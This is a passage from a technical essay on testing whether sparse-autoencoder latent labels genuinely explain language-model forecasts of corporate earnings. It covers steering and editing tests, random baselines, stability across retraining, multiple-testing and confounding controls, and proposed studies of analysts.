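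Lowering the latent also raised the Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 4.51 for a portfolio that buys the firms with positive answers and shorts the others. With ten years of data, the formula used earlier gives each ratio a standard error of about 0.32. The difference between the ratios has a smaller error because the two portfolios hold many of the same stocks, and the paper reports that the steered portfolio earned significantly more than its relation to the unsteered one would predict. However, the steering strengths were compared on the same ten years of returns. Choosing a strength on the first five years and testing it on the last five would give a more reliable figure.

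The higher Sharpe ratio may reflect lower volatility, since the portfolio now has more firms on its short side. It probably doesn't come from better judgements about individual alerts, because as the latent falls, average returns rise more on negative alerts than on positive ones, and the gap between them shrinks.

Chen and colleagues observe that steering seems to shift Gemma's threshold for a positive answer. Anyone with access to the answer probabilities can shift that threshold directly, by raising the required probability of P until 58.4% of alerts qualify. If the resulting portfolio had the same Sharpe ratio as the steered one, the latent would have added nothing to the forecast, even if its label was right.

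### Editing a document to test a classifier

None of these experiments tests the regressions that take latents as inputs, because those regressions don't use Gemma's answer. Raising a latent's value directly in a regression wouldn't test its label either, because the log-odds would change by the latent's weight times the increase whether or not the label was correct.

The matching test for such a classifier is to change the document. Editors rewrite a transcript so that only the labelled concept changes, then run the new version through Gemma, the SAE and the regression. If the label explains the forecast, the latent and the prediction should both move. The change in the log-odds splits exactly into the part that passes through the labelled latent $k$ and the part that passes through the others:

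$$\Delta = w_k\,\Delta s_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\Delta s_j$$

In the earlier call, the "supply shortages" latent had a sum of 370, of which 150 came from remarks about shortages. The editors replace these remarks with statements that supplies are plentiful, and the sum falls to 220. If the latent's weight is −0.004, this raises the log-odds of a positive surprise by 0.6. If the log-odds rise by 0.8 in total, the latent whose label the analyst sees accounts for three quarters of the change.

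Other outcomes would point to specific problems:

| Labelled latent | Prediction | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Hardly moves | The latent has little weight, or other latents offset it |
| Hardly moves | Moves | Shortages matter to the classifier, but through other latents |
| Hardly moves | Hardly moves | The label is wrong for these calls, or the edit was too weak |

Even a large change is weak evidence without controls, because any rewriting changes many latents. One control is an unrelated edit of the same length in the same part of the call, such as a rewritten remark about a new board member. If this changes the shortages latent by 10 and the log-odds by 0.05, the shortages edit clearly had a larger effect. If it instead changed the log-odds by 0.7, the forecast would be sensitive to rewriting in general. A second control is to measure how much the shortages edit changes randomly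 chosen latents with similar average sums. If they change as much as the labelled latent, its change is no evidence for the label. Paraphrases that still mention the shortages should leave both the latent and the forecast roughly unchanged.

The edited call should have the same number of tokens as the original, since the sums grow with length. If an analyst later asks about the shortages, that question has to change as well, or the call will contradict itself. The editors shouldn't know the latent's weight or the original forecast. They should also add mentions of shortages to calls that don't have any, because an effect that appears only when they remove text may come from the removal itself.

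Running the classifier on the four sentences about supply and natural gas would show whether the same concept affects both latent 24250 in the earnings-call study and the forecast. If the latent responds to supply but the forecast responds to gas, the label "economic supply dynamics" would describe the latent accurately but explain the forecast wrongly.

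## Control experiments: random networks, retrained dictionaries and chance findings

An edited earnings call needs an unrelated edit for comparison, because any rewriting changes some latents. The procedure that produces the list of labels needs a comparison too. Anyone who trains an SAE, labels its latents and keeps the ones that best predict an outcome will end up with a list, even if the SAE has found nothing real about the language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. Researchers should run the same method on randomised versions of the model or the data, and count a result as evidence only if it clearly beats what those versions produce. (The title alludes to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs, because the analysis ran thousands of tests without correcting for their number.)

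### Labels from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this idea to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. In one version they kept the original embeddings (the input vectors that represent tokens), and in another they randomised those too. They also used the models as they were before training. In the last version, they kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

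They trained SAEs on all of these, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled and judged 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. Shortcuts in the fuzzing test, such as counting the marked tokens, would probably have raised the noise version's scores too, so they can't explain much of this result. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored higher than the randomised ones.

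An SAE trained on a random network can have latents that score well, because the network still gives a word a similar vector each time it appears and the SAE can assign a latent to that word. The table shows four of the latents that Heap and colleagues published, with the words that activated each one in the three passages where it was strongest.

| Network | Activating words | Label |
|---|---|---|
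| Trained, layer 8 | "Development", "Authority" | "Nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business" |
| Untrained, layer 4 | "papers" | The word "papers", in contexts such as academic or court documents |
| Random, original embeddings, layer 24 | "tasks" | "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished" |
| Random throughout, layer 20 | "Stark" | "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something" |

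The last label is wrong, because its passages are about Starkville, a lighting company and Tony Stark. The label about tasks and responsibilities would look reasonable beside an earnings forecast, although the latent may do little more than count one word. The trained network's latent isn't clearly different on this evidence, because all three of its passages contain the phrase "Economic Development".

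To tell the trained networks from the randomised ones, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens, much as Chen and colleagues did for topics. A latent that fires on a single token scores zero. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks and stayed lower in the randomised ones. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different words and still matched their labels.

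A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling procedure. The commenter also found it unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the data rather than the model. Heap and colleagues say only that high average scores don't prove an SAE has found learned computations. They cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

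For a regression on earnings calls, a latent that reflects the data may be good enough, since the regression only has to predict earnings. But if the "uncertainty" latent gets nearly all its activation from the word "could", a count of that word would work as well, without a language model or an SAE. A regression on word counts would therefore be an easy control to run. A more demanding control would use latents from a randomised Gemma. Of the financial studies described so far, only Roy and colleagues' included an untrained network, whose latents did nearly as well as the trained network's.

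### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline has a fixed random decoder, and another has a fixed random encoder. A third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, which can change during training, but each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular).

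The table gives their results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that the smaller version of the earnings-call study uses. The probes predict properties of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from the one or five most relevant latents. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | One-latent probe | Five-latent probe | Editing |
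|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matches trained SAEs on every measure, although the paper concludes that its baselines "match" them. The abstract's baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from different baselines. In 30 comparisons across two models and three layers, which used a different type of SAE from the abstract's scores, trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used three training runs, so some of those without a significant difference may have been too imprecise to show a real one.

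The soft-frozen decoder also leaves a lot of room for learning, despite its name. A direction at the limit, with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31. In the SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested this way, the tighter limit lowered the one-latent probe score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The decoder's freedom to learn therefore explains only part of their result.

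The financial regressions use only activations, which the encoder computes. An SAE with a fixed decoder can still learn which passages should activate each latent, so the closest control for a financial study is an SAE with a fixed random encoder. This control did clearly worse than the trained SAE on the probes, and its labels were worse too. In the version for which Korznikov and colleagues report label scores, about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on a detection test, whereas the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90. Still, 30% of 16,384 latents would be nearly 5,000 with passable labels, so a study could fill a table of 15 latents from the random encoder alone.

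They also trained SAEs on synthetic data built from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope, explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common. If language models behave similarly, an SAE is least likely to recover rare concepts such as a breached loan covenant. But the result depends on the SAE's design. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the directions in this test, and 99.9% when all directions were equally common. In another synthetic experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% with K = 20 but 23.4% with K = 50.

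In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish what the two kinds of randomisation test. Randomising the language model shows which results need no learning by the model, while randomising the SAE shows which need little learning by the SAE. Neither shows that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues call their paper a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". Whether a particular latent passes a test that its random counterparts fail remains an open question.

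### Whether a "risk" latent would appear again

A latent can beat random baselines and still depend on the size of the SAE. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 and two from Gemma Scope. Some latents improved the reconstruction when added, which means the smaller SAE had not captured that information. Others overlapped with latents already in the smaller SAE and improved the reconstruction only when they replaced those latents.

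Larger SAEs can also merge concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so two fire on a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so only one fires and the sparsity penalty is lower. They found similar combinations in GPT-2, where a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

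The same could happen to risk and industry. A small SAE might have one latent for risk and others for banking and oil. A larger one might have a latent for risk at banks and another for risk at oil companies, both labelled "risk". If oil companies did badly in the training years, a regression could give the oil-risk latent a large negative weight and the bank-risk latent almost none. An analyst who saw the label "risk" would not know that the latent also identified an industry. Leask and colleagues consider the choice of SAE size subjective and recommend trying several sizes.

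Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

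The unstable latents fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens and the stable ones on 0.44%, and removing the unstable ones had much less effect on GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable latents' labels and 11% of the stable ones', while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable latents' labels and 32% of the stable ones'. GPT-5 could classify latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. A latent with a label such as "expressions of risk" is therefore more likely to be stable than one for a word fragment, but confirming that it is stable requires retraining the dictionary.

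A similarity threshold of 0.7 is well above chance, because in GPT-2's 768 dimensions even the best match among 16,384 random directions would usually have a similarity below 0.2. Average similarity is easier to misread. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in runs with little computation, the similarity between trained SAEs was within 1.5% of that between random ones, even though the trained SAEs' reconstruction error seemed to have settled. Matching decoder directions also don't guarantee that two latents fire on the same text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) requires both the encoder and the decoder weights to match, a stricter criterion that is more relevant to a regression on activations.

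Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied largely the same region of GPT-2's internal space but divided it differently, so a latent can disappear after retraining without its information being lost. If a forecast relies on such a region, the joint contribution of its latents will probably survive retraining better than any single latent's contribution. Researchers could check this by repeating the analysis with a second SAE and comparing groups of latents instead of individual ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a latent's reappearance doesn't show that its label is right, since a mislabelled latent can also reappear every time.

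### How many latents predict by chance

Even if none of an SAE's latents were related to earnings, testing each one at the 1% level would flag about 164 of 16,384 latents as predictive, or about 1,311 of 131,072. If the latents were independent, the strongest of the 16,384 correlations would typically be about 4.1 standard errors from zero. In a sample of 500 calls, that is a correlation of 0.18 with the earnings surprise, which would look fairly strong for financial data.

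If $R$ latents pass a test at level $\alpha$ out of $m$ in total, the share that passed by chance is at most about

$$\frac{m\alpha}{R}$$

If 400 of 16,384 latents pass, up to 41% of them could be noise. A stricter threshold reduces this share. To have at most a 5% chance of even one false finding, a latent should pass only if its estimate is at least about 4.7 standard errors from zero, or 5.1 with 131,072 latents. That threshold would also discard many latents with a real but weak relation to earnings.

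Selecting the top 1,500 latents by rank instead of using a threshold doesn't prevent chance findings, because 1,500 latents would be selected even if all of them were noise. The earnings-call study's AUC on later calls is evidence that its selected latents are informative as a group, but not that any particular latent is.

People can usually find an explanation for whichever result ranks highest. Each layer of the Mamba network that Roy and colleagues studied has a gate that controls how much new input enters its memory. An earlier version of their paper described one layer as detecting crises and two others as filtering out noise. After they added controls, the gate's average value differed by only about 1% between rising and falling markets, and no layer stood out. They withdrew this interpretation, although it had sounded reasonable and the statistical tests had supported it.

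Shuffling the outcomes shows what a method finds by chance. Researchers randomly reassign the earnings surprises among the calls and rerun the whole analysis, including the ranking, the choice of cut-off and the final regression, perhaps 999 times. If the real AUC is higher than all but nine of the shuffled ones, its p-value is 0.01. Shuffling also accounts for correlations between latents, which are not reflected in the figure of 164. With many correlated latents, one shuffle might produce 20 false findings and another 700.

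### An accurate label for the wrong cause

A latent can pass all these tests and still be misleading. In a made-up example, a latent labelled "cautious language" fires in 200 of 400 earnings calls, half from energy firms and half from software firms. Oil prices fell that year, so energy firms missed their forecasts more often than software firms. Energy executives also happen to speak more cautiously.

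| Calls | Latent fires | Latent doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80 of 160 missed (50%) | 20 of 40 missed (50%) |
| Software | 4 of 40 missed (10%) | 16 of 160 missed (10%) |
| All | 84 of 200 missed (42%) | 36 of 200 missed (18%) |

Across all the calls, firms missed their forecasts more than twice as often when the latent fired. The difference is about 5.2 standard errors, enough to pass a threshold corrected for testing 131,072 latents. But within each industry, firms missed equally often whether or not the latent fired. It predicts misses only because it fires more often for energy firms, which miss more often than other firms.

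The label could be accurate, because the latent may well respond to cautious language. But an analyst who saw the label beside a forecast would draw the wrong conclusion, since the caution in this call is not a sign of trouble. Steering and detection tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they don't involve earnings.

Suppose that oil prices recover the next year, and 10% of energy firms and 20% of software firms miss their forecasts. If the latent fires as before, firms miss in 12% of the calls where it fires and 18% of the others, so the "cautious language" latent now predicts fewer misses. The same pattern can arise with two periods instead of two industries. If executives spoke more cautiously in a recession year, when more firms missed, the latent would identify the year.

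### Controls for a financial study

Shuffling outcomes only among calls from the same industry and quarter would detect the problem, because it keeps the link between industry and earnings. The latent would then do no better with the real outcomes than with the shuffled ones. Shuffling outcomes over all 400 calls would not detect the problem, because it breaks that link.

A regression can hold several alternatives fixed at once. If $y_{it}$ is firm $i$'s earnings surprise in quarter $t$, $r_{it}$ the latent's activation per token and $n_{it}$ the number of tokens in the call, one can estimate

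$$y_{it} = \beta r_{it} + \gamma \log n_{it} + a_i + b_{kt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $a_i$ is a constant for each firm $i$, and $b_{kt}$ is a constant for each industry $k$ in each quarter $t$. The coefficient $\beta$ measures whether a firm does worse than usual after a call in which the latent fired more than usual, relative to firms in the same industry and quarter and after adjusting for the length of the call. In the example above, $\beta$ would be about zero.

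A latent with a $\beta$ near zero can still improve a forecast, and an investor may not care whether the signal comes from the industry or the executives' words. The latent could also identify firms whose executives are always cautious and whose results are always weak. Its label would then describe a lasting trait of the firm, so an analyst shouldn't present it as news from this call.

Random latents are another useful comparison, provided they fire about as often as the selected ones. When Roy and colleagues ablated the 67 latents that ever fired in Mamba's last layer, the squared error of its return forecasts rose by 0.122. Ablating 67 random latents raised it by only 0.00002. But if they drew the random latents from all 1,024, only about four would ever have fired, and removing the others would have changed nothing. In an earnings study, researchers could replace the selected latents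 with random ones that match them in firing rate and average activation, then fit the regression again. If the AUC hardly changed, the selected latents' labels would explain little.

Testing the selected latents in later years removes most chance findings. Of the 164 noise latents that pass at 1% in the first period, on average fewer than two would pass again in a second, and fewer than one would pass with the same sign. The researchers must fix the list, the signs and the threshold before looking at the later data. The second period should also differ economically from the first, because a latent that stands for energy firms will pass again if oil prices keep falling.

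A last control tests whether analysts can tell which labels explain a forecast. They receive a transcript and two lists of labels, one from the latents that contributed most to the forecast and one from other latents, and say which list explains the forecast. The other latents should fire about as strongly on the same transcript, otherwise the analysts could reject "oil and gas exploration" just because the firm is a bank. In 40 independent trials, guessing would give 20 correct answers on average, and 26 or more about 4% of the time. If the analysts do no better than guessing, the plausibility of the real list is not evidence that it explains the forecast.

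## What people gain from labelled latents

An accurate label helps an analyst only if it lets them do something better, such as spot a forecast that is likely to be wrong or remove an input that shouldn't matter.

### Five students and a news classifier

Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, an interactive tool for exploring a text classifier through its latents, and tested it with five doctoral students who research interpretability. Each session was a two-hour video call. After an introduction and some practice questions, the student had 30 minutes to explore a news classifier. Students could choose a type of error, such as science articles misclassified as business, and rank the latents by how often the articles that activate them are misclassified that way.

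The students found these rankings helpful and clear. They scored the tool between 70 and 90 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, with an average of 79, which counts as "good".

The students had more trouble with the latents themselves. Some latents had no clear meaning, and others didn't respond as expected when students typed in test sentences. For some latents with high error rates, the snippets were too short to tell whether the classifier or the article's official category was wrong. One student thought the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool. Most students also wanted to see every latent that fires on a given text. An analyst would need the same information to understand a single forecast.

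The practice questions checked that students could operate the tool, but the pilot didn't measure whether they understood the classifier better afterwards. It also had no group working without latents. SAEfarer displays example passages instead of written labels, so the pilot can't show what labels add.

### Correcting a classifier

Labels could also help someone fix a classifier. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (2025) describes doing this with a language model in place of a human reviewer. GPT-4o-mini summarised the ten passages that most strongly activated each latent, then used written guidelines to judge whether the latent was relevant to the task. Latents with a clear meaning but no strong relevance counted as "unintended". One such latent, in a detector of toxic messages, responded to the word "According".

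The classifier is a logistic regression on the dense vector of Mistral 7B. The method subtracts the unintended latents from that vector and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{CE} + \beta \sum_{k \in U} |\theta \cdot d_k|$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, $\theta$ holds the regression's weights, $U$ is the set of unintended latents and $d_k$ is the direction of latent $k$. The penalty grows when the weights point along the direction of an unintended latent. It is needed because the rest of the vector can still carry the information after the latent is deleted. For example, an earnings classifier without the "oil and gas exploration" latent would still have plenty of other signs that a firm drills for oil.

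The F1 score was higher than that of the best competing method by 5.59% for detecting toxic messages, 0.97% for predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, and 3.03% for diagnosing disease from conversations with doctors. Subtracting the latents without the penalty gave no significant improvement over a classifier with no regularisation. The toxicity result is the most encouraging because the test messages came from a different source than the training data. The diagnosis dataset has only 529 conversations.

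The competing methods include dropout and a general penalty on large weights, but not a penalty on randomly chosen latents, so the improvement may not depend on the labels. An earnings study could make this comparison by having analysts mark the latents they consider irrelevant, then refitting the classifier and testing it on later years.

### Auditing a text detector

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a classifier using only latents whose labels passed a test. They took latents from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, had a language model label them, and scored each label with a variant of fuzzing. Latents whose labels scored above 0.7 became the inputs to a logistic regression that distinguishes AI-written from human text.

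Excluding the other latents can reduce performance only slightly. The AUC on a test set unlike the training data fell from 0.959 to 0.953 with SAEs fine-tuned on the detection texts, and from 0.942 to 0.882 with the original Gemma Scope SAEs, which the financial studies also use. Both versions still beat a fine-tuned Gemma without an SAE, which scored 0.856.

Dugan and colleagues also tested the labels by editing documents. They gave Gemini one label at a time and asked it to rewrite a document without the trait it described, then compared the change in the detector's log-odds with the latent's stated importance. On academic peer reviews, the rank correlation was 0.69–0.81, depending on the version of the detector, and the direction agreed in 89–99% of cases. On a broad mix of texts, the correlation was 0.36–0.62 and the direction agreed in 60–81% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

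The labels then helped explain why every detector trained on the peer reviews was suspiciously close to perfect. One of the most influential latents responded to double colons after bold headings, and it fired on 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another responded to opening square brackets and fired on 22,541 reviews by Llama and 7 by people. These labels are good reason to doubt that the detector would work on reviews with different formatting.

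This is a benefit, but the people who found the problem had built the detector, so their finding doesn't show how much an outside auditor would learn. Gram2vec, a simpler detector, would also have been easy to audit because its inputs already have names. It counts more than 930 predefined traits, such as punctuation marks and parts of speech, and it was also nearly perfect on the peer reviews. On the broader test set, however, its AUC was only 0.777, against 0.953 for the fine-tuned SAEs. Latents therefore improved detection most on the kind of text where their labels were less reliable.

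### Using latents to find hypotheses

Researchers can also use latents to form hypotheses about what predicts an outcome, then test those hypotheses without the latents. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* with a method called HypotheSAEs. They train a small SAE on one vector per document, pick the latents that best predict the outcome, and have a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". Another language model then decides which new documents fit the label, and the final test uses these decisions instead of the activations.

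Movva and colleagues prove how closely a label must match its latent for this to work. Suppose the outcome is whether a firm misses its forecast. Let $S_{latent}$ be the difference in miss rates between calls where the latent fires and calls where it doesn't, and $S_{label}$ the difference between calls that fit the label and calls that don't, both as absolute values. Then

$$|S_{label} - S_{latent}| \le \frac{1-m}{\min(u, v)}$$

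where $m$ is the smaller of the label's precision and recall, $u$ is the share of calls where the latent is silent, and $v$ is the share that don't fit the label. If the latent fires on 10% of calls, 10% fit the label and $m$ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.11. A latent with a difference of 30 percentage points would then guarantee at least 19 points for its label. If $m$ is 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.44 and the label might predict nothing.

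Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: clicks on news headlines, ratings in restaurant reviews, and the party of speakers in Congress. In the held-out tests reported in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, 45 of the 60 were significant after correction for multiple tests, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. One of these, HypoGeniC, asks a language model for hypotheses directly. It produced 20 significant ones but predicted almost as well:

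| Dataset | Measure | HypotheSAEs | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | AUC | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Restaurant reviews | $R^2$ | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Congress | AUC | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The main advantage of latents here is that they produce more distinct findings. One of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses for restaurants was disappointment with the meal, which nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning. It also cost less for the speeches, at $1.29 compared with $11.02 for HypoGeniC.

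These hypotheses are only correlations, and a financial version would have to account for industry and period. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) notes that the selection step can use any statistical model, so researchers can adjust for such variables when they choose latents. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes generating many hypotheses from latents and using a method that tests many at once.

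### Discovering a concept and detecting it

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that latents are better for discovering unknown concepts than for working with known ones. They point to two large comparisons in which the researchers named the concepts in advance. In the first, which covered 113 classification tasks, classifiers using latents did no better than classifiers using the dense vector. In the second, which covered 500 concepts, logistic regression on the dense vector and asking a language model each detected the concepts better than latents did.

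In discovery, researchers don't know in advance which concept to ask about, and an SAE gives them a long list of candidates. Peng and colleagues say errors also do less harm here, because researchers can label the documents for a candidate concept and check whether it predicts the outcome. They also report that human raters found hypotheses from HypotheSAEs more helpful than those from other methods. This is evidence that people value the hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses improved their decisions.

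Peng and colleagues discuss two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering a model's behaviour, involve known concepts. Others think the distinction between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, since newer methods have made latents more competitive on known concepts. Peng and colleagues accept that latents may prove useful for known concepts too.

Checking the candidates catches false hypotheses but not missed ones, which is another weakness in the argument. If no latent represents breached loan covenants, or the latent that does is mislabelled, the researchers may never test whether breaches predict bad quarters. HypoGeniC's results also show that language models can discover predictive concepts without an SAE, though they find fewer.

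An earnings classifier involves both discovery, such as finding that latents for supply shortages predict earnings, and detection, such as deciding whether a particular call discusses shortages. An analyst who sees "supply shortages" beside a forecast will assume that the call discusses them, but the two large comparisons suggest that a latent is the wrong tool for detecting a known concept. Researchers could instead use latents to find the concept, have a language model check each call for it, and fit the forecasting model to those answers.

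*Sparse Reasoning Chains* turns latents from earnings calls into a written explanation of a firm's risk. An SAE extracts concepts from a language model's internal state, and a second model combines them with evidence from the call. According to the abstract, its explanations are more faithful than a language model's own account of its reasoning and more coherent than mechanistic interpretations, but it gives no figures. Each comparison is with a method that is probably weak on that measure. Both claims could be true even if the explanations were less faithful than the list of latents and less coherent than the model's own account. A fluent explanation could also make a wrong label more convincing, so the important test is whether readers notice when one of the concepts is false.

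### Cheaper explanations

Word lists are the simplest alternative to labelled latents. Loughran and McDonald published theirs in 2011, with separate lists of words that express negative sentiment, positive sentiment or uncertainty in financial reports. An analyst can see exactly which words in a transcript were counted. A count of "shortage" doesn't show whether the word refers to the firm or to a competitor, but the analyst can find out by reading the sentence.

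Speeches in Congress illustrate how much a word list can miss. Movva and colleagues compared their hypotheses with 300 short phrases that Gentzkow and colleagues had linked to one party or the other. Counts of the phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses raised it to 0.74. After adjusting for the phrases, 28 of the 33 remained significant. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. For example, Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, and the matching hypothesis specified that the speaker was criticising the companies.

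The improvement isn't due entirely to the SAE, because a language model read the speeches to decide which hypotheses applied. A bag-of-words regression, which learns a weight for every word, might also beat a fixed list of phrases. For earnings calls, a bag-of-words regression would be the closest equivalent to a regression on summed latents, and an analyst could check each input by searching the transcript.

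The other alternative is to ask a language model whether a call mentions supply shortages, a lowered forecast or a contract dispute. Running the 9,324 calls of the earnings-call study through GPT-4o-mini once would cost about $16, assuming 11,000 tokens per call and the price per token that Movva and colleagues paid in early 2025. The model could quote the passage behind each answer so that an analyst could check it. Someone has to choose the questions, but experienced analysts already know many of the warning signs of a bad quarter. Latents would be worth the extra trouble if they led analysts to useful questions they hadn't thought of.

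### Testing whether labels help analysts

A study of the benefit to analysts could measure whether labels help them predict a classifier's errors. Everyone would receive the same transcripts and the same forecasts from a regression on latents, including the predicted probabilities, since a forecast near 50% is obviously more likely to be wrong. The groups would differ only in the explanation:

| Group | Explanation beside the forecast |
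|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Labels of the latents that contributed most, with their signs |
| 3 | The same display with labels from other latents |
| 4 | Words from a bag-of-words regression trained to imitate the forecasts |
| 5 | A language model's answers about concepts chosen by analysts |

For each call, the analysts estimate the probability that the forecast is wrong. Comparing groups 2 and 4 shows whether labels are more useful than words. Group 3 shows whether the labels' content matters or analysts just do better when they have a list to think about. The calls should date from after the classifier's training data, and the firms' names should be removed so that analysts can't recall what happened.

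If half the forecasts in the study are wrong, guessing would classify 50% of them correctly. Suppose analysts with word lists reach 55% and analysts with labels reach 60%. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 1,500 judgements per group, or 30 analysts who each assess 50 calls. The number needed would be higher, perhaps double, because judgements by the same analyst or about the same call are not independent. Five people assessing 30 calls each would give a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a single group, nearly as large as the 5-point difference.

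The study should also measure trust, which can rise without any gain in understanding. Suppose that analysts without an explanation accept 70% of correct forecasts and 50% of wrong ones, and that with labels they accept 85% and 70%. The analysts trust the classifier more but are worse at telling when to trust it. With equal numbers of correct and wrong forecasts, the share of good decisions falls from 60% to 57.5%. If a questionnaire asked only whether the labels increased the analysts' confidence, the labels would appear to have helped.

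The analysts could then try to improve the classifier. Each group would choose the same number of inputs to remove, based on either the latents' labels or the words in the bag-of-words regression. The researchers would refit both models, test them on later calls, and compare the results with those from removing inputs at random. They would also time each analyst to see whether the labels save time compared with reading the transcript, even if they don't improve decisions.
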